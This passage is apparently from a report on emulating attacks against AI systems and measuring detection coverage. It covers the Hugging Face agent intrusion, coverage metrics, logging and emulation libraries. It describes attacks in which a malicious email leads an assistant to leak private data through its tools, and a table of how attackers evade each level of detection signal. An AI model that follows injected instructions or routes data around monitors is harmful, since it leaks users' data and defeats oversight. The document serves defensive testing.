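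A script containing only the successful steps would misrepresent the attack, so a realistic plan should include some of the failed and repeated actions. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, counts 56 of the actions, about 0.3%, as data theft and says that most of the others achieved nothing. The agent also repeated actions that had already worked. These failures and repeats give defenders many more chances to notice an intruder, but they also make the few actions that matter harder to find.

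Hatagale suggests replaying the intrusion and recording which action first triggers each defence. This measure is useful because an alert at action 400 is much more useful than one at action 11,000. But he refers to a released corpus of all 17,600 actions, whereas Hugging Face's replay page shows only representative commands. Each team would therefore have to write its own sequence, and two companies could compare their results only if they used the same one.

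Elastic has tried a more limited replay. It created mock data from the public reports and fed them to its own product, which grouped the separate events into one attack. Such a test can show whether software or analysts would make sense of the alerts they received, but not whether a company's sensors would have produced those alerts, because the mock data replace the sensors' output.

The accounts disagree about why Hugging Face did not react sooner. According to noze, several security layers raised signals that nobody put together in time. Hatagale says the company's system did connect them, but gave the alert too low a priority to page the staff on call. Hugging Face's list of repairs fits the second version better, since it includes paging someone within minutes of a serious alert on any day. The busiest day of the intrusion, with 7,677 actions, was a Saturday. A team testing for this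 weakness should therefore run its plan on a weekend and keep going until a person responds.

The agent also compressed and scrambled much of its data. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. A team that searches its logs for a marker, as in the mail plan, should also search for common encodings of it, or it may wrongly conclude that nothing left the company.

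## 2024 to 2026: measuring detection coverage

Running a few emulation plans shows a company which attack steps its defenders noticed. Managers usually want a broader figure, detection coverage, which is the share of relevant attack behaviour that the company's rules and monitors recognise. Many companies calculate it by counting the labels on their detection rules, which is quick but gives little evidence of whether the rules work. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers developed better measures for ordinary networks, and most of the ideas also apply to AI systems.

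### What a green square means

The usual coverage map is an ATT&CK table that shows a technique in green if at least one detection rule is labelled with it. TeskaLabs (2026) publishes maps like this for its monitoring product, using darker green for techniques with more matching rules and grey for those with none. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) also counts labels, listing how many rules four public collections have for each technique.

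A map like this is good for finding techniques that have no rule. The green squares are harder to interpret, because a rule may detect only one of many ways to carry out the technique, or search for evidence that the company doesn't record.

The security company Conifers examined 14,652 rules used by its customers. According to Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, 47% of the rules in the average organisation needed attention, for one of five reasons:

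- The logic was wrong, for example because a condition could never be true.
- The records that the rule needed had stopped arriving, had never arrived or had changed format.
- The rule searched the wrong table.
- The rule duplicated another one.
- The rule raised so many false alarms that analysts had learned to ignore it.

A coverage dashboard still showed all of these rules as deployed. The 47% overstates the share of rules that would miss an attack, because duplicate and noisy rules do raise alerts. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reports that CardinalOps, another security company, found that 13% of rules could never trigger.

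The two companies' coverage totals are much further apart. CardinalOps found that companies had coverage for 21% of ATT&CK techniques, while Conifers put average coverage at 64%. CardinalOps looked only at the central systems that collect security logs. Conifers also included the rules built into email, cloud and other products, and counted only the techniques relevant to each customer. A company could therefore improve its figure substantially just by changing what it counts.

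### Four rule sets and their labels

In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined whether label counts are a sound measure of security. In October 2022 they collected the rules of three commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) and of Sigma, a free collection with many contributors. They kept the rules with ATT&CK labels and dropped commercial rules that the vendors had retired or not yet finished. They then counted how many of the 191 techniques in ATT&CK at the time had at least one rule.

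| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques with a rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

Many of these techniques had only rules that the vendors considered minor. When the researchers counted only rules rated high-risk or above, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black did not give its rules risk scores.

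Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three commercial products. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions of them to work out why, and sometimes found several reasons for one technique. For 21 techniques, the suggested detection methods were ineffective, often because they would raise too many false alarms. A vendor that tried to cover every technique would therefore have to write many bad rules. Thirteen techniques target systems other than the computers these products monitor, and eight take place on third-party platforms, such as when an attacker reads a company's social media.

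The researchers also checked whether vendors use the labels in the same way. They found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware or hacking group, that at least two of the commercial products had rules for. The products agreed on only 37 of the 296 labels they gave these threats (12.5%). For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared a single label.

Some of that disagreement is reasonable, because a hacking group does many things and each vendor may have written a rule for a different one. But vendors also disagreed about nearly identical rules. Elastic and Splunk both had a rule for suspicious uses of nslookup, a Windows program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled this as an attacker controlling a compromised machine, while Splunk labelled it as data theft. So the same command would turn a different square green depending on which product a company used.

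Virkud and colleagues conclude that the labels help analysts understand an alert but are a poor measure of what a product can detect. A risk-assessment company told them that some of its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". The researchers read the rules without running any attacks, so they could show that the labels are unreliable but could not measure how many attacks each product would miss.

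### Counting the ways to carry out a technique

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a more detailed measure that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense proposed in September 2026. It counts implementations, the behaviourally distinct ways of carrying out a technique. For example, an attacker can create a Windows scheduled task with a command-line program, a PowerShell script or an XML file, or by editing the Windows Registry directly. These are different implementations because they interact with the system differently, which can leave different traces. Changing the task's name creates a new procedure but not a new implementation.

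If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, implementation coverage for that technique is 2/8. The Center compiled its catalogue of implementations from ATT&CK's examples and Atomic Red Team's tests, using a language model to break them down into steps.

The Center also scores each detection on robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate the signal that a rule depends on. Precision is how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity.

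Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), an earlier release of the same project, ranks robustness on five levels. The examples below are invented, and apply the levels to an assistant that follows a malicious email and leaks private data:

| Level | What the signal depends on | Example of a signal | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values that change easily | The subject line of a known malicious email | Changes the subject line |
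| 2 | A tool the attacker brings | A phrase that one attack program puts in every email | Uses another program |
| 3 | A tool already on the system | Any use of the assistant's mail tool | Makes the assistant use its calendar tool |
| 4 | Some implementations of the technique | A message or invitation to somebody the user never mentioned | Makes the assistant publish the data on a web page |
| 5 | The technique itself | Private data leaving through any of the assistant's tools | Has to use a different technique |

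The level 3 signal is fairly robust but has very low precision, because every legitimate email triggers it. The level 1 signal is precise but fragile. A level 5 rule would be ideal if software could reliably recognise private data, but Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* warns that an assistant's summaries can evade conventional filters for data leaks. For instance, a filter that searches for the exact text of a contract would miss a paraphrase.

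The Detection Coverage Calculator, software from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, reads rules in Sigma format and calculates all three scores automatically. The Center's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone are not enough to judge how deep or good the coverage is.

This is a clear improvement on the coloured map, because a company can see from a score of 2/8 how much work is left. But the calculator assumes that logs arrive as expected, so a rule could still score well after its logs had stopped arriving. A replay would expose that failure immediately.

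The fraction also depends on how finely the catalogue divides the technique. If the catalogue split one of the two detected implementations into two, the company's score would rise from 2/8 to 3/9 without any change to its defences. Every implementation also counts equally, even if attackers use one of them nearly all the time.

### Why one test case is not enough

Anyone who measures coverage by replaying attacks must also decide how many tests each technique needs. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) argues that one test is never enough, using the example of two programs that find out which users are connected to a machine, as an intruder might do to locate an administrator's account. Both programs call the same Windows function, but one is a PowerShell script and the other is written in C and runs inside software the attacker has already installed.

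SpecterOps compares two public Sigma rules. One searches PowerShell's logs for the name of the script's function, so it detects only the script. The other looks for the remote request that Windows makes whenever a program calls the underlying function, so it detects both programs.

If a tester runs only the script and gets an alert, the alert could come from a rule that recognises that particular tool or from one that detects the underlying behaviour. Vendors often keep their rules secret, so the tester may not be able to check directly. The tester can find out by also running the C program, which only the behaviour-based rule would detect. If a different rule catches each program, SpecterOps advises assuming that both rules recognise only particular tools until further tests show otherwise.

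A single alert from a first test shows that the logs arrive and that somebody has connected a rule to them, though not how easily an attacker could avoid that rule. If the test goes unnoticed, the company has found a gap with very little effort. The article therefore goes too far when it calls a first test "as good as meaningless" even when the defenders detect it.

The same approach works for the email assistant. Suppose the team's malicious email makes the assistant send a record to an outside address, and an alert follows. The rule may have matched a familiar phrase in the email or responded to the assistant writing to a stranger. To find out which, the team can repeat the attack with an email in another language. If the assistant sends the record again but no alert follows, the rule probably depended on the wording. If the assistant ignores the new email, the team has learned nothing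 about the rule, because the behaviour it was supposed to detect never happened.

### What an AI system can record

All of these measures assume that the defender has suitable records. For AI systems, the main ones are:

| Record | Attacks it can reveal | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Direct prompt injection, attempts to extract hidden instructions | Omits text that the model read from other sources |
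| Retrieved text | Indirect prompt injection through emails, files and web pages | The log may store only a file's name, which is little help if somebody later edits the file |
| Tool calls and replies | Data theft through an agent, poisoned tools | Nothing may link the call to the text that caused it |
| Access to model files | Theft or replacement of a model | Covers only storage that the company controls |
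| Number and pattern of queries | Model extraction, searches for adversarial examples | An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts |

An assistant reads an email, searches for a document and sends a message hundreds of times a day. Each event looks normal by itself, so the link between retrieved text and tool calls is especially important. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls a technique "ambiguous" when the usual records cannot show whether the intent was malicious. It advises finding the smallest set of logs that can separate attacks from normal use. It compares logs by scoring each one for detail, noise, speed, resistance to evasion, the number of implementations it covers and the context it adds. For the assistant, a shared ID connecting each tool call to the email that prompted it would add a lot of context with almost no overhead.

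Recording events at a point the attacker cannot bypass also helps. SpecterOps' better rule worked because both programs made the same request. A company can create a similar point for its agents by sending every tool call through one gateway and logging it there.

Attackers can prepare some attacks where the defender has no records. They can compute adversarial examples on a stolen model, or poison a public dataset months before the defender downloads it. The defender may be able to record the adversarial example or the download, but it should leave the preparation out of its coverage figure.

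How much a company can observe also depends on who runs the model. Intrinsec distinguishes assistants that a software supplier hosts from those that a company runs itself. With a hosted assistant, the customer controls settings and access, but the supplier manages the model, so the customer sees only the records that the supplier chooses to pass on. The customer may therefore have no chance of detecting an attack that a company running its own assistant might detect.

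### Privacy and prompt logs

Prompts are unusually sensitive records, because employees ask chatbots about their health, their pay and their colleagues. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis and a stated purpose for processing personal data, to collect only the data it needs for that purpose, and to delete them once it no longer needs them. A company can log prompts for security under these rules, but will struggle to justify keeping every prompt indefinitely in case it proves useful.

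Security is another reason for restraint in logging, because an intruder who can read the prompt log may not need to attack the chatbot. Intrinsec lists data leaks through logs and transcripts as a separate threat, and counts two real incidents among its 36 cases.

One compromise is to keep the full text for a few weeks and less revealing details, such as tool names, document IDs and times, for longer. Deleting the text makes some attacks harder to investigate. If a malicious email plants an instruction in an assistant's memory and the assistant acts on it two months later, the company may have deleted the only copy of the email. Automatic removal of personal data can also delete the outside address that received a stolen file.

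A testing team should apply the same logging settings to its test account as to everyone else's. The test account contains only invented data, so nobody will object to logging everything it does. But if real employees' prompts are shortened or deleted, the test will make detection look better than it is.

### Rules and measurements for ATLAS techniques

Public detection rules for attacks on AI systems have begun to appear. Sigma lists Agent Threat Rules, an open format for rules about threats to AI agents, as a related project. Elastic, whose ATT&CK labels Virkud and colleagues studied, also used ATLAS entries when it analysed the Hugging Face intrusion. Companies will no doubt want coverage maps for ATLAS too. There is no reason to expect vendors to apply ATLAS labels more consistently than ATT&CK labels, especially while MITRE is adding techniques every month.

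Measuring coverage properly would mean running several implementations of each ATLAS technique against a monitored system and counting the alerts. Neither Virkud and colleagues nor Feffer did this. Both analysed the contents of detection rules, and both used ATT&CK rather than ATLAS. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has built scenarios for attacking a company chatbot, but its account of them includes no detection results. The Center's calculator would also need new data to score rules for chatbots, because its field-level mappings are for Windows Security logs and Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool. For now, a company that wants a coverage figure for its own assistant has to list implementations and run them.

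### One technique, seven coverage figures

Suppose the company with the email assistant does this for Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the ATLAS technique in which an agent's own tools carry data out. The team thinks of eight implementations and has time to replay five:

| How the assistant sends the data out | Replayed | Logged | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails it to an outside address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
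| Uploads it to outside storage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Puts it in a calendar invitation to an outsider | Yes | Yes | No |
| Creates a public link to a document | Yes | Yes | No |
| Requests a web page with the data in its address | Yes | No | No |
| Posts it in a chat channel that includes outsiders | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adds it to a public code repository | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Enters it in a form on a website | No | Unknown | Unknown |

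The company could truthfully report any of these figures:

| What it counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques with a labelled rule | 1/1 | 100% |
| Replayed implementations that left a record | 4/5 | 80% |
| Known implementations that the team replayed | 5/8 | 63% |
| Known implementations that left a record | 4/8 | 50% |
| Logged implementations that raised an alert | 2/4 | 50% |
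| Replayed implementations that raised an alert | 2/5 | 40% |
| Known implementations that raised an alert | 2/8 | 25% |

The 100% figure is useless. The most cautious figure is 2/8, with the three untested implementations counted as failures. If all three would have raised alerts, coverage would be 5/8. The company can therefore report that its coverage is between 25% and 63%, based on tests of five of the eight implementations.

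The individual results are more useful than the percentages because they show what to do next. The company needs a new log for web requests, since no rule can work without one. For invitations and public links, it already has the records and only needs rules. The last three implementations need tests. A company that reported only "40% detected" might spend money on better rules and still miss every web request.

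NetSPI's *How to Paint a Comprehensive Threat Detection Landscape* recommends recording prevention separately from detection. This distinction matters for agents because they often ask for permission before they act. If an employee refuses to let an assistant send an email during a test, no email will appear in the mail server's log. Counting that test as a missed detection would lower the company's measured coverage even though the attack was prevented.

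The 25% score can understate or overstate the company's defences, depending on the attacker. If nearly all real attackers use email, the company will detect most of them. An attacker who has studied the company's defences will choose a method that neither of the two working alerts detects.

### Nine true alerts among a thousand false ones

A rule that detects every replay can still be useless in practice. Suppose an AI service receives a million prompts a day, of which ten are attacks. Its detector recognises 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts:

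| | Attacks | Ordinary prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| No alert | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are genuine, or about 0.9%. In general, if N prompts include A attacks, the detector recognises a share d of the attacks, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then:

share of alerts that are genuine = dA / (dA + f(N − A))

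At five minutes per alert, checking every alert would take the analysts 84 hours a day, or more than ten full shifts. They would probably start to skip alerts, much as the analysts at CISA's Organization A missed genuine ones among thousands of false alarms.

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% hardly helps, because it adds only one genuine alert a day and 99% of alerts are still false. With detection still at 90%, cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms a day, and 8% of alerts are genuine. For half of all alerts to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 ordinary prompts.

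Few detectors are likely to be that accurate from a prompt's text alone, so it makes sense to combine signals. Suppose the service raises an alert only when the assistant also contacts an unfamiliar address soon after a flagged prompt. If this happens after 80% of the correctly flagged attacks but only 1% of the false alarms, the analysts get about seven genuine alerts and ten false ones a day, and can check them all in an hour and a half. But the service now detects 72% of attacks instead of 90%.

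The number of false alarms also depends on the size of the service. At a company whose staff send 2,000 prompts a day, the original detector would raise about two false alarms a day, which one analyst can easily handle.

Emulation measures only the detection rate. To find the false-alarm rate, the team has to run the detector on a large amount of ordinary traffic. If 10,000 ordinary prompts produce no false alarms, dividing three by 10,000 gives an upper bound of 0.03%. At a million prompts a day, that bound allows up to about 300 false alarms daily. Ruling out a rate above one in 111,000 would take about 333,000 ordinary prompts with no false alarms.

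## What a useful emulation library should contain

An emulation library stores attacks so that other people can run them later. A good entry records whatever a colleague repeating the test would otherwise have to guess. The team that tested the email assistant knows what it planted, which logs it checked and what counted as success, but much of this may exist only in one tester's notes. By the time a colleague repeats the test, that tester may have left and the developer may have replaced the model.

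### What each field is for

Each entry should identify the source incident and state how strong the evidence is, so that a tester can decide whether the attack is worth her time. An attack that criminals used on a bank deserves more attention than one that researchers tried on their own copy of a product. The writer should also mark any step that he guessed. The entry should list the ATLAS release alongside the technique's identifier, because the catalogue changes every month and has renamed techniques before.

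Each entry should then give the type of target and the attack's preconditions. An attack that relies on a model's scores can't start if the model returns only a verdict, and a test that never started should not count as a pass. The entry should also list the parameters a tester may change, such as addresses, accounts and the number of queries. Changing anything else would make it a different attack.

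Each entry should offer several implementations of the attack, since a detection rule that recognises one may miss the others. It should specify a harmless payload, such as a marker in place of stolen data. The writer should set the success test and the number of trials before anyone runs the attack, because a tester who chooses them afterwards can nearly always find a reason to call the result a success.

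Each entry should list the telemetry the attack is expected to produce, which helps to explain a missing alert. If the log lacks the expected record, the company has to fix its logging. If the record is there, the company needs a better detection rule, and the entry should suggest one or two.

A benign twin is legitimate activity that resembles the attack as closely as possible. For the email assistant, the twin might be an employee's request to find a document and send it to a client. A rule that fires on both the theft and the twin does not distinguish theft from legitimate use. Running a twin takes minutes, but it does not replace measuring false alarms on a large amount of ordinary traffic.

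Clean-up needs more care than it usually gets. Atomic Red Team's *Contributing* requires clean-up commands that users can run repeatedly without errors and that don't delete software the test depends on. Caldera runs clean-up commands in reverse order, so it undoes the last change first. For an AI system, clean-up must also restore the memory and search index, or one trial may affect the next.

Finally, the entry should list an owner, a review date and the model versions the team has tested. Without an owner, an entry can stop working and nobody will notice.

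### A complete entry: copying a spam filter

The invented entry below follows the attack on Proofpoint's mail filter, in which researchers trained a copy of the filter on the scores it left in email headers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Proofpoint case in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, 2020 |
| Strength of evidence | Worked against a commercial product; researchers did it, not criminals |
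| Catalogue | AML.T0024.002 (Extract AI Model), ATLAS release 2026.07 |
| Target | A spam filter that the team trained on public email, on a test server with the company's usual logging |
| Preconditions | The tester can read a mailbox behind the filter, and email headers show the filter's score |
| Implementations | A: one sender, 5,000 emails in an hour. B: one sender, 250 emails a day for 20 days. C: 50 senders, 100 emails each, in an hour. D: one sender, 100 emails a day for five days, chosen because the copy finds them hard to classify |
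| Parameters | Mailbox and sending addresses |
| Harmless payload | Old public emails, half of them spam, without links or attachments; the copy stays on an isolated machine |
| Success test | The copy and the filter give the same verdict on at least 900 of 1,000 new emails, half of them spam |
| Trials | Five for each implementation, with different emails and a new mailbox each time |
| Expected telemetry | Time, sender, mailbox, score and verdict for every email |
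| Candidate rules | 1: one sender sends a mailbox over 1,000 emails in an hour. 2: a mailbox gets over 200 outside emails in a day. 3: as rule 2, and the filter calls at least a fifth of them spam and at least a fifth legitimate |
| Benign twin | An outside monitoring service sends 5,000 outage alerts to one mailbox in an hour |
| Clean-up | Delete the emails, mailboxes, scores and copy; restore the filter if it learns from incoming mail |
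| Tested versions | Test filter 1 and 2, with dates and results |
| Owner and review | Mail security team; 1 March 2027, or when the filter or the ATLAS entry changes |

A copy that guessed at random would agree with the filter on about 500 of the 1,000 emails, so 900 is a meaningful threshold. If the mail server removes the score before delivery, the tester should record that the configuration blocked the attack. Removing the score may also be a simple way to defend the company's real filter.

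The team can work out in advance what each rule should do:

| | A | B | C | D | Benign twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Alert | None | None | None | False alarm |
| Rule 2 | Alert | Alert | Alert | None | False alarm |
| Rule 3 | Alert | Alert | Alert | None | None |

Rule 3 looks best because outage alerts all get similar verdicts, while the attacker needs a mixture of spam and legitimate mail. However, a busy public address also gets such a mixture every day, so the team should add such an address as a second twin. None of the rules catches D. That matters only if D passes the success test, and 500 emails may be too few to train a good copy.

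The evidence that criminals extract models is thin. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) lists model extraction through queries as one of four "documented attack classes", but it draws partly on academic research.

### What existing formats leave out

Four formats described earlier supply some of these fields. Arsenal's abilities use CALDERA's file format, and garak's *Writing a Probe* lists the attributes a probe's author can fill in. The Atomic Red Team column combines the project's guidelines with an older version of its specification file.

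| Field | Atomic Red Team test | Arsenal ability | garak probe | InjectLab rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and evidence | Link where possible, no rating | No | Link, no rating | No |
| Catalogue identifier and version | Identifier only | Identifier only | Tags from several taxonomies | Its own identifier |
| Target and preconditions | Operating system, required software, administrator rights | Operating system, required facts | Language | No |
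| Several implementations | As separate tests | As separate abilities | Usually many wordings of one method | No |
| Parameters | Yes, with defaults | Yes, filled from facts | Some run settings | No |
| Harmless payload | Up to the author | Up to the author | Up to the author | Up to the author |
| Success test and trials | Description of the expected output | No | Detectors; five attempts by default | Example answers |
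| Expected telemetry and rules | No | No | No | No |
| Benign twin | No | No | No | No |
| Clean-up | Yes, where needed | Yes, where needed | No | No |
| Tested model versions | Not applicable | No | No | No |
| Owner and review date | Date of last update, on the website | No | No | No |

Atomic Red Team is best at setting up and cleaning up, and garak is best at checking whether an attack succeeded. Howard kept InjectLab's format minimal to encourage people to adopt it. A prompt that plants an instruction in an agent's memory needs clean-up, though one typed into a chatbot with no memory may not.

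The empty row for telemetry is the most surprising. The stated main objective of Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team* is to find out whether a company's monitoring produces telemetry that helps identify attacks, yet its test format has no place to list that telemetry. One likely reason is that security products record the same command differently. A library can get round this by naming the event, such as "the assistant called its mail tool", and letting each company note where its own logs record it.

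CALDERA gives each ability a visibility score, 50 by default, and skips abilities whose score exceeds the operation's limit. An operator can also set a score to rise when CALDERA finds a particular antivirus product. The scores help an emulation team avoid detection, but a defender can't use them to work out which log to check.

Splunk has built a practice lab that uses Promptfoo to attack a language model and an MCP server on a local machine, then sends the raw logs to Splunk's own product, where analysts can write rules from them. A library could similarly run each entry's attack once and save the logs with that entry.

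### Which entries to write first

An entry this thorough takes time to write, so a team should begin with techniques that attackers have used, that apply to its own systems and that leave something for defenders to see. A company whose supplier hosts the email assistant's model might sort four candidates like this:

| Candidate | ATLAS label | Relevance | What defenders could see | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
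| Poisoned agent tool | Realized | High | Tool descriptions, replies and some network traffic | Write first |
| Agentic Resource Consumption | Feasible | High | Tool calls and spending | Write second, because it is cheap to test |
| Malware in a model file | Realized | None at present | File scans and new processes | Wait until the company hosts a model |
| Working out who was in the training data | Feasible | Low | Queries that look normal | Leave out |

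Even if defenders cannot see an attack, it may be worth testing whether their defences prevent it. A company should also avoid writing entries just to cover every technique. Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* announced in March 2026 that the project's website now shows which techniques have no test. This helps volunteers find something to contribute, but a company has no reason to write a test for a system it doesn't own.

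Public collections can supply some of the test prompts. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of these collections by the security company HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer advised against using HackAPrompt, one of the largest with 602,000 prompts, because its prompts are unlabelled and cover a narrow range of attacks. It recommended a set of only 5,000 prompts, 60% of which are harmless.

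Those 3,000 harmless prompts are also a quick way to check a detector. If none raises a false alarm, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 0.1%, provided the company's own prompts are similar. They may not be, since employees write about invoices and clients in ways a public collection won't match.

### Keeping entries current

Yin (2026) argues in *Autonomous Threat Emulation and Detection Using Agentic AI* that static tests quickly become obsolete. This is true of tests that depend on exact wording, because a developer can train a model to refuse that wording. A test of the assistant's logs should last much longer, because it can use any email.

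It is therefore better to schedule reviews around events than by the calendar alone. A new ATLAS release requires a check of the identifiers, which a script can do. A change to the log format requires one assisted run of each affected entry, to confirm that the expected records still arrive. A new model requires full trials. Suppose a library has 40 entries with four implementations each. Running each implementation 59 times takes 9,440 runs, or about 79 hours at 30 seconds per run. If an attack fails all 59 times, the upper bound on its success rate is below 5%. Ten trials of each implementation would take 13 hours and could run overnight, with the full set reserved for new models.

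An emulation library also needs ordinary software maintenance. Atomic Red Team runs automatic checks on every new test before a maintainer reviews it, and asks authors to use permanent links to outside code so that the code cannot change unexpectedly. By contrast, Arsenal's code was last changed in August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms.

The detection rules in a library need their own deployment process. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a release platform that lets a supplier update its detections of attacks on language models without interrupting customers' work. Replaying attacks to find gaps is much less useful to a company that can change its rules only twice a year.

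### From a threat report to a playbook

Language models can now do some of the writing. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, built a system that turns a report on an intrusion into a CALDERA playbook and runs it. A person first writes a description of the test network, including its machines, software and accounts. The system then works as follows:

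1. A language model reads the report in chunks and lists the attacker's goals, leaving out details of the victim's network.
2. The model turns each goal into commands for the test network, chooses an ATT&CK technique for each and records which steps depend on others.
3. The system converts the steps into CALDERA abilities and puts them in order.
4. CALDERA runs them. If a command fails, the system sorts the error into one of four types: bad syntax, a missing resource, an unmet dependency such as insufficient rights, or a timeout. The model then rewrites the command, using the error message and a record of earlier repairs. The system makes up to three rounds of repairs.

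The researchers used 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency, averaging 41.5 pages. Playbooks written with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of four models overall, had about 27 abilities each. About 70% of these abilities ran at the first attempt and 84% after repairs. Writing and repairing a playbook took 3.3 minutes and cost $0.35 on average.

The repairs worked much better for some errors than others:

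| Type of failure | Failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Bad syntax | 245 | 101 (41%) |
| Unmet dependency | 117 | 32 (27%) |
| Missing resource | 31 | 19 (61%) |
| Timeout | 26 | 4 (15%) |
| Other, not attempted | 57 | 0 |
| Total | 476 | 156 (33%) |

A command can run without faithfully replaying the attack. On average, 74% of a playbook's techniques appeared in the report, but the playbook included only 52% of the report's techniques. In one case, 35 techniques were missing. The model had merged some of them into other steps, such as creating and starting a Windows service in one command, but it had left out others entirely, including a web shell (a page through which an intruder sends commands to a server).

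The instructions also allow the model to substitute a harmless stand-in, such as a command that prints text, when the real step is impossible. A stand-in would presumably run but test nothing. Some repairs replaced a missing tool with one built into Windows, or moved files from a protected folder to a public one. The playbook then runs, but the defenders see different telemetry from what the real attacker would have left. A person should therefore compare every repaired step with the report before the playbook enters a library.

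Choi and colleagues compare their speed with MITRE's public evaluations, which released 14 scenarios between 2019 and 2025, or about one every five months. But how often MITRE publishes scenarios gives little idea of how long each one takes to write.

AURORA, an earlier system, chooses from 5,555 ready-made actions, whereas the new system writes new commands. In a comparison on ten reports, 61% of AURORA's steps ran without repair, compared with 33% of the new system's, which rose to 65% after repairs. This suggests that a stock of working procedures remains valuable even when a language model plans the attack.

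The researchers tested only Windows networks, with Windows Defender switched off, and included no attacks on AI systems. Extending the method to such attacks would be difficult because the repair loop depends on error messages. When an assistant ignores a malicious email, it returns a normal summary and no error. A system that kept rewriting the email until it worked would also be carrying out an adaptive attack rather than replaying the documented one.

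### From a threat report to a detection rule

Each playbook in the library should come with rules for detecting the attack. In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested whether AI agents could write such rules. They ran attacks based on 37 public reports, using an isolated part of Microsoft's cloud, and saved the logs, which also contained harmless background activity. An agent had to find the right report, explore the logs, and produce a Sigma rule and a working query.

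The full test has 50 tasks: 25 on Linux machines, 17 on Microsoft's service for running containers, and 8 on its wider cloud. The quality of the final rule and query counts for 65% of the score, and intermediate steps, such as choosing suitable logs, count for the other 35%.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 model configurations, with 0.637 out of 1. It earned 76% of the available points for intermediate steps but 57% for the final result. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM*, a later blog post, adds an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and raises the top score to 0.685. Developers have released stronger models since, so current agents would probably do better.

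The average score across models fell from 0.585 on Linux tasks to 0.517 on container tasks and 0.282 on wider cloud tasks. All eight cloud tasks involve multi-step attacks, with evidence spread across different logs. Evidence of attacks on agents is often spread out in the same way.

But CTI-REALM contains no attacks on AI systems either, so how well agents would write detection rules for them is unknown. Its logs also cover only one to three days and far less activity than a large company produces, so a rule could score well on CTI-REALM and still produce too many false alarms for analysts to handle. Microsoft recommends that people review such rules before using them.

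The answer keys may be the most useful part for library designers. Each lists the expected ATT&CK techniques, the logs that should contain evidence, and patterns that identify the attack in particular fields. This is close to the telemetry field that the four library formats lack. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that giving GPT-5-Mini written advice on workflow, tools and common rule patterns raised its score from 0.371 to 0.432, closing a third of the gap to GPT-5.

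### Indicators that companies can share

Companies often exchange indicators of compromise, which are evidence that a system has encountered something malicious, such as a file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) or a server's address. Krawczyk and colleagues asked what the equivalents would be for AI systems. Their clearest examples are the file hashes, repository names and network addresses that security companies have published for malicious models on Hugging Face. Other companies can search their own records for these without running anything dangerous.

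These indicators are precise but easy to avoid, because changing one byte of a file changes its hash. The researchers therefore suggest similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar fingerprints. Software can then flag a file whose fingerprint differs in only a few positions from that of a known malicious model. The technique comes from malware analysis, and Krawczyk and colleagues review it but don't test it on models.

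Similarity hashing has difficulty with attacks like Lazarus, which changes fewer than ten neurons. The altered model would closely resemble the clean original, so a fingerprint that tolerates small changes could easily miss the alteration, and might also flag the original as malicious. Similarity hashing looks more promising for finding repackaged copies of a malicious file.

Prompts are harder to share. An injected email may contain names or internal addresses from the victim's organisation, and removing them can also remove what made the attack work. A description of behaviour, such as "the assistant read an outside email and then contacted a new address", reveals less and still applies if the attacker rewords the email, but the recipient has to turn it into a rule for its own logs.

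There is not yet much to share. Krawczyk and colleagues found few documented cases of malicious models and counted only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on AVID's website.

### Whether to publish runnable attacks

A description of behaviour is fairly safe to publish, but an intruder can use a runnable attack as well as a tester can. The best argument for publishing runnable attacks is that most companies cannot write their own tests. A small firm with one security employee can run an Atomic Red Team test in minutes, and two firms that run the same test can compare results. Customers can also use public tests to check a supplier's claims without relying on the supplier's demonstration. Other projects can adapt public tests, as CTI-REALM did with several from Atomic Red Team. Criminals already trade methods, so secrecy may hold back defenders more than attackers.

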